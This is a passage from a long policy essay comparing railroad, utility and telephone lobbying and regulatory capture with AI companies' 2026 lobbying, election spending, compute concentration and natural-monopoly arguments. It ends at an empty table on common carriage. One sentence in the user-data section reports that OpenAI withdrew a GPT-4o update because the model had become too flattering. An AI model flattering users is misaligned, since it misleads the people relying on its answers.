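It is hard to say how well the utilities' political efforts worked. Presidents Coolidge and Hoover both blocked bills for federal power at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, but they opposed public power on principle and might have done so anyway. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, and the commission's findings strengthened the case for breaking up the holding companies.

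### The telegrams from Warren, Pennsylvania

In 1935 Congress considered a bill to dismantle most of the electric holding companies. Telegrams opposing it poured into Washington. Denis Driscoll, a Pennsylvania congressman, received more than 800 from the small town of Warren and noticed that a suspicious number of the senders had surnames from the start of the alphabet. The supposed senders he contacted knew nothing about the telegrams.

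A Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama investigated the telegrams. A young Western Union messenger testified that an employee of Associated Gas and Electric, Howard Hopson's company, had paid him three cents for each signature he collected. Other names had come from the town directory, and someone had burned the telegraph office's copies. The committee traced about 250,000 telegrams to the utilities' campaign, which cost more than $1.5 million. Most were not forgeries, since companies also urged shareholders and employees to send telegrams and paid for them.

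The campaign may have helped persuade the House to vote in early July to remove the bill's harshest clause. But the scandal broke soon afterwards, and the act that President Roosevelt signed in August still ordered the breakup of most holding companies.

### How the Defense Department helped AT&T

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. By then the Bell System was an important military contractor. It had built radar during World War II and was developing anti-aircraft missiles. In 1949 it also began running the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory at the government's request.

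Defense Department officials asked the Justice Department to postpone the case in 1952. In July 1953 the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, that splitting up the company would harm national security. A House subcommittee under Emanuel Celler found in 1958 that Wilson had based his letter on a draft from AT&T. Its investigators also obtained a memorandum in which AT&T's general counsel wrote that Brownell had suggested to him that the company could find some practices to give up without real injury to its business. The settlement of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric.

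The department may have been acting in good faith. Officials who depended on Bell engineers for missile defences had their own reasons to fear a breakup, whoever drafted the letter. This kind of influence is hard to police because the company is useful and the officials who can judge its claims are also its customers.

### Did the regulators serve the industries?

Regulatory capture is the process by which an agency comes to serve the industry it was set up to regulate. The economist George Stigler set out the standard version of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry will usually acquire regulation for its own benefit, because government can give it things the market cannot, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors and legally enforced prices. Politicians supply these in exchange for votes and money. Customers lose more in total than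 the industry gains, but each loses too little to make organising worthwhile.

Stigler tested this on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed most with railroads that carried freight short distances, so he expected stricter limits in states where rail hauls were short. He also expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. The data fitted both predictions, though they cannot show how legislators reached their decisions.

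In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko similarly argued that railroad executives were the most important advocates of federal regulation from 1877 to 1916, because their own agreements to limit competition kept collapsing and they preferred one federal regulator to many hostile states. An 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who later became attorney general, offers some support. Olney advised the president of the Burlington railroad not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, since its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and it satisfied the public. But that president wanted the commission gone, which suggests that the industry had not been united in asking for it.

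Other historians raised a larger objection to Kolko's account. Robert Harbeson pointed out in 1967 that shippers had pushed hardest for the important laws. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that after 1906 the commission refused rate increases the railroads needed, which left them short of investment. Martin's and Kolko's accounts conflict, and Martin's is more convincing for the decade before the First World War.

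The commission later became far more protective. From 1935 it also regulated interstate trucking, limiting both the entry of new firms and the prices they could offer. The Federal Communications Commission upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto a telephone receiver to give the speaker privacy, until a court overruled the agency in 1956. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the first states to set up electricity commissions had lower electricity prices and profits before regulation than the states that waited, and that both rose afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators were responding to overcharging.

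The industries also lost some large fights. Railroads hired a publicity firm to plant articles against stronger rate regulation in 1905, but the Senate passed a bill to strengthen it the next year by 71 votes to 3. Electric companies failed to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority or the breakup of the utility holding companies. Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory in 1976 to allow for such results. In his version, a regulator balances the industry's support against that of its customers, so neither side gets everything it wants. Companies in these three industries seem to have had more influence over how agencies worked from year to year than over Congress when voters were angry.

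### What AI companies spent on lobbying

Lobbyists for AI companies must report their federal spending every quarter. The table's figures for the first half of 2026 come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Meta's figure is an estimate based on its reported 15 per cent drop in spending between the two quarters.

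| Company | January–June 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $13 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | about $6.5 million | – |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | – |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.20 million |
| Oracle | – | $2 million |
| Nvidia | – | $1.25 million |

Spending by the largest companies, which lobby on many subjects besides AI, was roughly flat, and the growth came from the model developers. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much in the first half of the year as in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI nearly twice as much. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. It also reports growth of 23 per cent over the previous quarter, which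 implies about $6.1 million for April to June. The table's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO's total may be higher because it also counted reports filed by outside lobbying firms, whose fees the companies may already include in their own totals.

### Election spending in 2026

Most AI election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the main groups by who funds them and what they want.

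| Group | Main funders | Aim | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Anthropic staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
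| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a liability for candidates | All 11 targets lost |

Estimates of AI money in politics depend on what is counted. Gage gives $72.3 million in reported spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) puts the total given by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. The Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, counts donations rather than spending, including donations to groups that do not have to name their donors.

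Some of the gap is money that never went into elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. Other money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

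The biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. Bores lost, as the industry's side wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation. Bores later said that the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

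AI groups then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Their ads didn't always focus on AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) reviewed more than 300 online ad campaigns. One ad told Utah voters that a Democrat had fought back against Trump's movement, while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

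### What the midterms showed

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

These results are weak evidence that the spending itself backfired, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the industry-backed candidates who lost were Republicans. The same doubt applies to the 11 defeats claimed by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which involve only ten people because both groups targeted Jon Husted in Ohio. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez of California, the only Democrat on either group's list, but one race proves little.

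Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In one poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The ballot measures are the firmest evidence because people voted on data centres directly.

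Campaign money can also work through fear. A legislator who expects a super PAC to spend $8 million against anyone who writes an AI bill may decide not to write one, and spending records won't show that influence. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, gave this worry as his reason for donating to candidates open to regulation (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). The cryptocurrency industry had relied on such a reputation since 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the industry's super PACs built up high win rates by backing safe candidates. In 2026 the main network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's money less after November, and thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

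### How the sums compare

AI groups' $79 million was a small part of election spending. AdImpact's *Political Projection Report* (2026) projected $5.4 billion of advertising for House and Senate races and $11.6 billion for all races in the cycle, so the AI total was about 1.5 per cent of the first figure and 0.7 per cent of the second. These shares are rough because super PACs also pay for more than advertising. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million, more than twice as much as AI groups.

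AI political donations look larger than the electric companies' spending as a share of revenue. Campaign Legal Center puts American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025, so the $180 million in AI donations is about 0.4 per cent. Electric companies took in roughly $1.9 billion in 1935 and spent at least $1.5 million fighting the holding-company bill, or about 0.08 per cent. But the utilities' figure covers only a few months of spending on one bill and leaves out the decade of publicity before it. The AI donations cover a whole election cycle, include money for and against stronger rules, and come partly from investors with other businesses. No comparable total exists for the railroads, whose passes and discounted shares never appeared in any public account.

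Political spending concentrated on one race may matter more than national totals. Insull supplied more than a quarter of one Senate candidate's primary money in 1926. Two AI networks spent more than $20 million on a single House seat in the New York primary.

### Old channels and new ones

Large gifts to politicians and payments that are hard to trace recur from Ames to the Delaware corporations. The wish for a single national rulebook recurs too. Kolko's railroad executives wanted a federal commission partly to escape state regulation, and Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws. Usefulness to the military may again be a channel of influence, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reported lobbying on defence procurement, but nobody has produced an AI equivalent of the letter AT&T helped to write. Reporting on the 2026 campaign has not revealed anything like the Warren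 telegrams either.

Companies have asked for regulation before, as Theodore Vail did for AT&T. In 2026, unusually, people and companies in the same industry paid for opposite sides of the argument, and the side favouring regulation spent more. Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation entrenches incumbents, which is essentially Stigler's argument, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also warns against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. The suspicion is reasonable, but what a law requires is a better guide to its effects than who backs it. Testing requirements that apply only to the most capable models would cost the leading developers more than anyone else. A licence that every developer needed, on terms only the largest could afford, would protect those firms as the trucking rules protected established carriers.

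AI companies also have a more direct route to public opinion than any railroad had, because people ask the companies' own models questions. The companies' employees have also become a political force. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. In 1935, by contrast, an employee of Associated Gas and Electric paid the messenger boy for signatures.

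## How concentrated compute and frontier models are, and whether they are natural monopolies

Railroads, electric companies and the Bell System could earn excess profits and buy influence because few companies could compete with them. Whether AI companies can do the same depends on how many companies operate at each layer of the AI supply chain and whether newcomers can still afford to enter.

### Who owns the computing power

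The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch compares chips by the peak number of simple calculations each can perform per second. The shares are approximate because a chip's usefulness depends on the job and the estimates leave out chips smuggled into China.

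Eight holding companies controlled a similar share of the investor-owned electricity business in 1932. But a household could buy power only from the company that owned the wire to its house, whereas a business today can rent AI chips from several cloud providers over the internet. National shares therefore understated market power in electricity and may overstate it in compute.

Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates what each leading developer had at the end of 2025:

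| Developer | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | probably just under half of Google's 4–5 million | Its parent company |
| Meta's AI lab | part of Meta's 2.3 million | Its parent company |

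These five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements appear on Facebook. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the total.

Their share may grow quickly. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If two companies start with a combined 20 per cent and keep growing at those rates, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, and the companies would need enormous sums to sustain that growth. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

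### Nvidia, the model makers and their prices

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a Wall Street estimate that Nvidia sold 98 per cent of the graphics processors that went into data centres as of early 2024. That category excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute and runs much of it on its own chips, so Nvidia's share of all AI compute must be well below 98 per cent. Nvidia's profit margin still suggests a lot of market power. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making and supplying its products. Some of that pays for research, but few manufacturers with close competitors have margins nearly as high.

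Positions have changed much faster among the model makers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft, while Google had 7 per cent. By early March 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $25 billion. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. OpenAI no longer had the market largely to itself, although ChatGPT was still by far the better-known consumer product, with about 900 million weekly users in February.

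Prices for a given quality of output have fallen steeply. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the price of text from its GPT-4 series by 92 per cent while making the models better and more than three times as fast. In 2025 it released o3 at $10 per million input tokens, and that August it released the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25. But the hourly price of renting the chips used for these models rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch thinks the most likely reason is demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

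Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. A developer that has to cut its prices while its costs rise is poorly placed to collect monopoly rent. If anyone was earning large rents then, it was more likely the chip designer than the model developers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The cost of sending wheat by wagon limited what a railroad could charge. Open-weight models similarly limit the prices of closed ones, because anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded model. A closed developer can charge high prices only for work that no open model does well enough, and that advantage lasts roughly as long as open models take to catch up.

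In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted how many days had passed since closed models reached the scores that open models had on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. On a broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

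Other measures give longer lags. Barry's October piece, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only hacking and computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in those skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare models for public questions, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth for real work. A customer choosing a model in late 2026 can expect the best open one to be three to ten months behind.

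Open models' lag behind closed ones has shrunk, though not steadily. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calculates that no open model matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about sixteen months after its release. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, nearly matched GPT-4o within seven months. In an investor's comparison (Tunguz, 2026), open and closed models were level for most of 2025, until a new generation of closed models pulled ahead.

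A constant lag also matters more when progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of task they can complete in half of attempts. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If closed models doubled twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also found that the best open model in September was close behind the leading closed one and was priced at 60 per cent as much.

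Open weights limit what model makers can charge, but do little to limit what chip owners can charge. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use it must still pay someone with a data centre. Hyperscalers can earn money whichever model the customer picks.

Developers can also compete through distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training their own model on the answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a passable imitation of an OpenAI one, using 52,000 examples that the OpenAI model had written. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. The leading developers forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models, but they find this hard to prevent because collecting answers for training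 looks much like ordinary use.

Distillation helps keep prices down, but it depends on access to the stronger model. If a developer sold its best model only to trusted customers, or kept it for its own use, competitors would take longer to copy it. Bell similarly protected its network by keeping independent telephone companies' subscribers off its long-distance lines.

### The formal definition

Economists write the condition for a natural monopoly, that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could, as

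C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

where C(Q) is the total cost of producing a quantity Q. The condition, called subadditivity, has to hold however the two firms divide the output between them. It concerns only cost. A market can meet it and still have several competitors, and a monopoly can exist without it, as Bell's did while it held the telephone patents.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates natural monopoly with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, so that a second factory would be a waste. But if the first factory is already running at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one just as cheaply, which would remove the case for a single owner.

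Training an AI model costs the same however many people use it, but the cost of serving it (running it for customers) rises with use. If two companies each train a model and split the customers, together they pay for training twice but pay no more for serving than one company would. The larger the training cost is relative to the serving cost, the more this duplication matters.

| Training cost | Serving cost | Total for one firm | Total for two firms | Extra cost |
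|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
| $3 billion | $4 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion | 43% |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $55 billion | $105 billion | 91% |
| $50 billion | $250 billion | $300 billion | $350 billion | 17% |

Every row meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly, because two training runs always cost more than one. Nearly all software meets it too, as McNish points out, yet nobody thinks one company should make all video games. How much extra society pays to have competitors matters more. In the first row it pays 17 per cent more, which it could easily recover if competition made the companies more inventive or held their prices down. In the third row the cost nearly doubles, and a second company would struggle to attract investors.

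The first row uses Goldstein and Salib's figures, which include a low estimate of the fixed cost. Their $1 billion is what some people guessed OpenAI would spend to train GPT-5. It leaves out experiments and failed runs, most of which a competitor would have to pay for again. The second row uses press reports from 2024, which put OpenAI's spending that year at up to $3 billion for training and nearly $4 billion for serving.

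The ping-pong example also fits AI less well than it seems to. When a data centre is full, a second company can build the next one as cheaply as the first could. But the first company can copy its existing model to a new data centre without training it again. Limits on capacity therefore weaken the case for natural monopoly much more in cloud computing than in models.

### Fixed costs and cheap followers

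The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the average cost of answering a query would keep falling as a company answered more of them, because training is expensive and answering is cheap. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, added that one model can do many jobs, such as planning a holiday and checking computer code, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries. They expected the market for the most advanced models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among the rest.

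Korinek and Vipra later wrote that spending on computing for the largest training runs had been roughly tripling every year. At that rate, a market of constant size could support fewer developers each year. But the market was also growing, and they said it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, accept that the largest training runs are expensive but argue that a competitor does not need to match them. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has halved about every eight months as methods have improved. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends a tenth as much gets a model that is much more than a tenth as useful. DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on the final training run of its V3 model, which outperformed GPT-4, a model that cost more than $100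 million. They argue that railroads would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

Their argument is strong for models a year or two old, but weaker for a company trying to stay a few months behind the leader. To work this out from the rates above, suppose the leader spends $10 billion on a training run today, its budget has tripled every year, and the cost of matching any given model halves every eight months.

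| Months behind the leader | What the leader spent at that time | Cost of matching that model today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 4 | $6.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 6 | $5.8 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 12 | $3.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 24 | $1.1 billion | $0.14 billion |

A company four months behind the leader would still have to spend about half as much, while one two years behind would need to spend only about 1 per cent as much. Cheaper chips would reduce all of these costs somewhat, but companies further behind would still need to spend much less.

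Open-weight developers seem to do better than this. They have stayed about four months behind the leaders on the broad measures, with far smaller budgets. Some may have found more efficient methods, distillation probably helps, and public tests may overstate their abilities. If distillation explains much of their success, they can spend less partly because the leaders have already paid for the expensive work, and a leader could make following much more expensive by limiting access to its models.

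Events since these papers appeared give each side some support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Revenue also grew quickly, and Anthropic's grew faster than its compute spending. So far, customers have paid enough to support at least two very large developers.

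The number of companies at the front rose and may now be falling. In September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and four were close together at the top. Korinek and Vipra cited xAI, Elon Musk's company, as proof that anyone with enough money could enter, since it had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole first data centre in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, to Anthropic. Anthropic is to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site. xAI is still building and has not left the market, but it evidently does not plan to use all its chips itself.

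### What a price war proves

Goldstein and Salib's most direct evidence is that the AI industry is competitive now. Companies keep overtaking one another, models keep improving and prices keep falling. But high fixed costs cause fierce competition first and concentration afterwards. Shippers in the 1870s saw similar competition among railroads, at least in cities that several lines served, before the rate wars ended in mergers and pools.

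Korinek and Vipra describe a similar sequence among internet platforms, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors became dominant. The leading AI developers were also losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, and Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses mostly to investment in growth. They may be right, but an investor can't easily distinguish a company that is building something valuable from one losing a price war, because both report losses.

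Railroad track lasts for decades, while an AI model is out of date within a year or so. When a railroad went bankrupt, its track stayed in place, and whoever bought it could keep undercutting the neighbouring line. When an AI company fails, someone else can use its chips, but its model soon has little value. This makes long price wars between the same companies less likely in AI, and the survivors still have to keep paying for new training runs.

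### User data and reinforcement learning

Narechania's second argument was that an early leader gets more users, and training on their questions improves the model, which attracts still more users, somewhat as social networks grew. Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was minor compared with the fixed costs. A telephone subscriber gains another person to call when someone joins the network, but a ChatGPT user gains nothing directly when someone else signs up.

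Goldstein and Salib think user data hardly matters any more. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check. Training then strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so progress depends on how many good problems and practice environments engineers can build. Training on users' reactions can even make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering, partly because of training on user feedback.

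This reply may become weaker in a year or two. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, identifies reinforcement learning from live user feedback as an area where closed developers could pull ahead of open ones. When a programmer accepts or rejects an AI agent's work, the agent's developer gets a signal that a practice environment can't fully reproduce. The company with the most programmers using its agent would collect the most of these signals, while a company that publishes its weights usually doesn't see how people use them. This is still a forecast, and the small lag of open models in 2026 suggests that the advantage hasn't been large so far.

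Practice environments also cost money to build, and their owner can use them to train any number of models, so moving from user data to reinforcement learning raises fixed costs even as it weakens the feedback argument.

### Scarce chips, data and people

The third argument is that early companies acquire inputs that latecomers can't easily buy. Vipra and Korinek named computing power, data and skilled researchers. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites were blocking the program that OpenAI used to collect text, so a new company could no longer gather the same material for free. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a company short of chips also struggles to hire.

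Goldstein and Salib answer some of this by arguing that reinforcement learning reduces the need for new text and that better methods reduce the need for computing power. They mostly don't address the markets for chips and cloud computing, though they agree that these look considerably more concentrated than the market for models.

The rise in chip rents during 2026 is evidence that compute is scarce, but not that it is a natural monopoly. Prices rise when buyers want more than sellers can quickly produce, even if there are a thousand sellers, as happens with wheat after a bad harvest. Rents should fall as manufacturers build more capacity, unless owners of existing capacity can stop others from building. Until then, companies that signed contracts early have an advantage. Anthropic agreed to expansions with Amazon and Google in April 2026, and a newcomer looking for the same chips that month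 would have had to outbid it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra raised one more possibility, called an intelligence feedback loop. A company with a better model can use it to build the next model faster. If further progress doesn't become too difficult, the leader moves further ahead with each generation until no one can catch up. Railroads had no such loop, because owning a good railroad didn't help anyone invent a better one.

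AI's share of this work has since grown considerably. In October 2024, Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the code the company added in September 2026. Anthropic also estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

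If the loop were already widening the leaders' advantage, open-weight models should have fallen further behind during 2026. They don't seem to have, at least on the broad public measures. One likely reason is that followers can buy the leaders' models and use them in their own research. The loop gives a leader a lasting advantage mainly when its private models are much better than those it sells, which is hard for outsiders to measure. This argument has the least historical evidence of all the arguments for a future AI monopoly, but fast-following is an answer to it only as long as the leaders keep selling their best tools.

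### What market power in AI could cost

Market power in AI can harm both workers and customers. Suppose an insurance clerk earns $50 for processing a batch of claims, and an AI system can do it for $5, including a fair return to its maker. If several companies sell such systems, the price falls towards $5 and insurance customers save up to $45. The clerk finds another job that pays $40 for the same hours. Together, the customers and the clerk are up to $35 better off, and the customers' savings are enough to compensate the clerk.

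A single supplier could charge $49, and the insurer would still replace the clerk to save $1. Customers then gain at most $1 and the clerk loses $10, so together they are at least $9 worse off, while the supplier collects $44 in rent. The country as a whole still gains if the supplier's owners live there, but loses if they live abroad.

The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton examine this kind of harm in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025). They worry that a supplier with market power can keep the savings from a new technology, preventing the lower prices that people usually say will make up for lost jobs. The railroad in the farm town also kept savings by charging just less than the wagon, but the farmers there did not lose their work.

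### McNish's test, layer by layer

McNish, whose history of natural monopoly covers the railroads' price wars, thinks that the formal definition catches far too much, and proposes five conditions that an asset should meet before government regulates it as a natural monopoly:

1. Its economies of scale never run out, either because average cost keeps falling or because each new user makes it more valuable to the others and people can't easily connect or use rival services.
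2. Competing versions differ little from one another.
3. Its owner can separate it from the rest of the business without losing much efficiency.
4. It has looked like a natural monopoly for a long time.
5. Regulating it would serve a compelling social purpose, which rarely includes lower prices alone.

The test applies to particular assets rather than to whole companies. McNish's main example is Google's index of the web, which covers about 45 billion pages, compared with 7 billion for Microsoft's Bing. The index might qualify even though the search engine built on it would not, because search engines can compete on how they rank and present results. The table applies the first four conditions to AI. Its judgements are rough and are not McNish's.

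| Condition | ASML's most advanced machines | Nvidia's chips | Cloud compute | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless economies of scale | Probably | Partly | Unlikely | In training, yes |
| Little difference between rivals | No close rival exists | Partly | Mostly | Disputed |
| Separable from the rest | Already separate | Already mostly separate | Yes, at some cost | Probably |
| Long tenure | Yes | About a decade | As a group, not as one firm | No |

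The fifth condition depends on what people use AI for. If AI comes to do much of the economy's work, or if losing access to it would shut a business down, the social purpose will be easy to identify at every layer. If it remains one useful kind of software among many, higher prices alone would not be enough for McNish.

**Chips.** ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are the closest thing to a natural monopoly in the AI supply chain. They took decades to develop, and ASML's former rivals Nikon and Canon gave up on the technology. Chipmakers buy only a few dozen a year, few enough for one company to supply the whole world. TSMC leads by a wide margin in making chips, but Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, and a new factory costs any of them billions of dollars.

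Nvidia has great market power but is not clearly a natural monopoly. It spreads the cost of design over many chips, and programmers have spent years writing software for its CUDA system, which makes its chips more useful to the next programmer. But Google and Amazon, two of its largest customers, now design their own chips. Anthropic uses chips from all three companies, so it does not depend on any one of them the way a farm town depended on its railroad.

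**Cloud.** Large data centres are cheaper per chip than small ones, but the savings eventually run out, and a company with ten sites has no obvious cost advantage over one with five when building another. In 2026 extra capacity was getting more expensive, whereas a natural monopoly needs costs to fall as it grows. xAI built one of the world's largest AI data centres within a few years of its founding. McNish lists Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds among markets that seem able to settle into workable competition between a few large firms. Those firms could still abuse their position, since customers find it expensive to switch and a few owners can watch one another's prices. That risk deserves attention from antitrust authorities, but it is a weak reason to treat cloud computing as a single network like a town's electric wires.

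**Models.** Frontier models meet the first condition, because competitors duplicate expensive training. They fail the fourth, since the lead has changed hands several times since 2023. The second is harder to judge. Goldstein and Salib stress that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's and that many pay for both. But in late 2024 the top model's answers beat those of the fourth-ranked model in only about 58 per cent of direct comparisons, which suggests that many customers would barely notice if they switched. Close substitutes are good for customers in the short run, but they leave companies with little except price to compete on, which was the railroads' difficulty.

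The market for models as a whole is not a natural monopoly for now, because lower-cost followers can supply most of what people want within a year of the leaders. The frontier may be a natural oligopoly, a market that a few firms can supply more cheaply than many. It could narrow to two or three companies if training and research costs grow faster than customer spending, or if AI-assisted research starts to lengthen the followers' lag. One or two years of data on the followers' lag and on costs relative to spending would be a better guide to whether this will happen than today's market shares.

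McNish's fourth condition, long tenure, guards against regulating a company that would soon have lost its lead, as Microsoft partly lost its threatening position of the 1990s. But waiting can also let companies consolidate for a long time, as electric companies did for decades before Congress acted on the holding companies in 1935. Keeping chips, cloud contracts and model weights available to new entrants would be easier than breaking up a monopoly later, and it doesn't require anyone to decide now whether AI will become one.

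## Common carriage and the duty to serve everyone on equal terms

A railroad could harm a shipper by charging him too much or by charging his competitor less. Common carriage deals mainly with the second harm, through a duty with four parts.

| Part of the duty | What the carrier must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
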